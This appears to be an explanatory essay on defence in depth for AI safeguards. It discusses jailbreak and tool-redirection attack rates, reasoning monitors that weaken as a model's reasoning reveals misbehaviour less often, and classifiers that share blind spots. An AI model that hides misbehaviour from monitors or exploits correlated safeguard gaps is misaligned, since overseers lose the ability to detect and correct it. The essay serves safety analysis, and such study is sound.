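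OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests on the model without the production classifiers, so the results measure refusal training but don't show how many attacks the complete system would stop. Half the prompts in the fixed-prompt test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. These prompts help show whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks.

Other tests in the card account for repeated attempts. In one, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. In another, the security company Gray Swan tested attacks that try to redirect the model while it uses tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce the 8.5% figure.

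OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, have become less reliable because Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. As with medical classifiers, an improved model can weaken an existing check.

### The case for defence in depth, and the problem of shared failures

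Bengio and colleagues use the term *defence in depth* for a chain of independent barriers like the one Hansson describes. They compare it to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together can greatly reduce the risk. The results from Sharma and colleagues support the argument, since most of the attacks that got past refusal training failed against the classifiers.

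The classifiers in Anthropic's prototype may not be independent. Vaccines and masks work in different ways, but both classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and both were trained on data generated with a single constitution. If the constitution leaves out a kind of harm, both classifiers may miss it, and if Claude 3.5 Sonnet misinterprets a passage, the classifiers may too. Multiplying their separate miss rates would then understate the risk, as it does for similar checks on a medical classifier.

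*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concerns models that predict how their surroundings will change. It recommends basing safeguards on partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted part can't defeat them all. Some of the most independent safeguards may lie outside the AI system. For example, Bengio and colleagues include controls on the materials needed for a biological attack among their safeguards. A supplier can refuse to sell a reagent without relying on a classifier or its training data.

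Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence about shared failures. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the better classifier's scores did with the probe's. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. This fits Littlewood and Miller's conclusion that a second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses.

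The probe is not fully independent, however, because it learned from labels produced by another Anthropic classifier and could inherit that classifier's mistakes. In addition, the correlation measures how similarly the checks rank exchanges, not how often both miss the same attack. Even a direct count of joint misses could be too low, because the researchers used language models to decide which answers were harmful. If those models share the classifiers' weaknesses, some harmful answers will pass every safeguard and be recorded as harmless.
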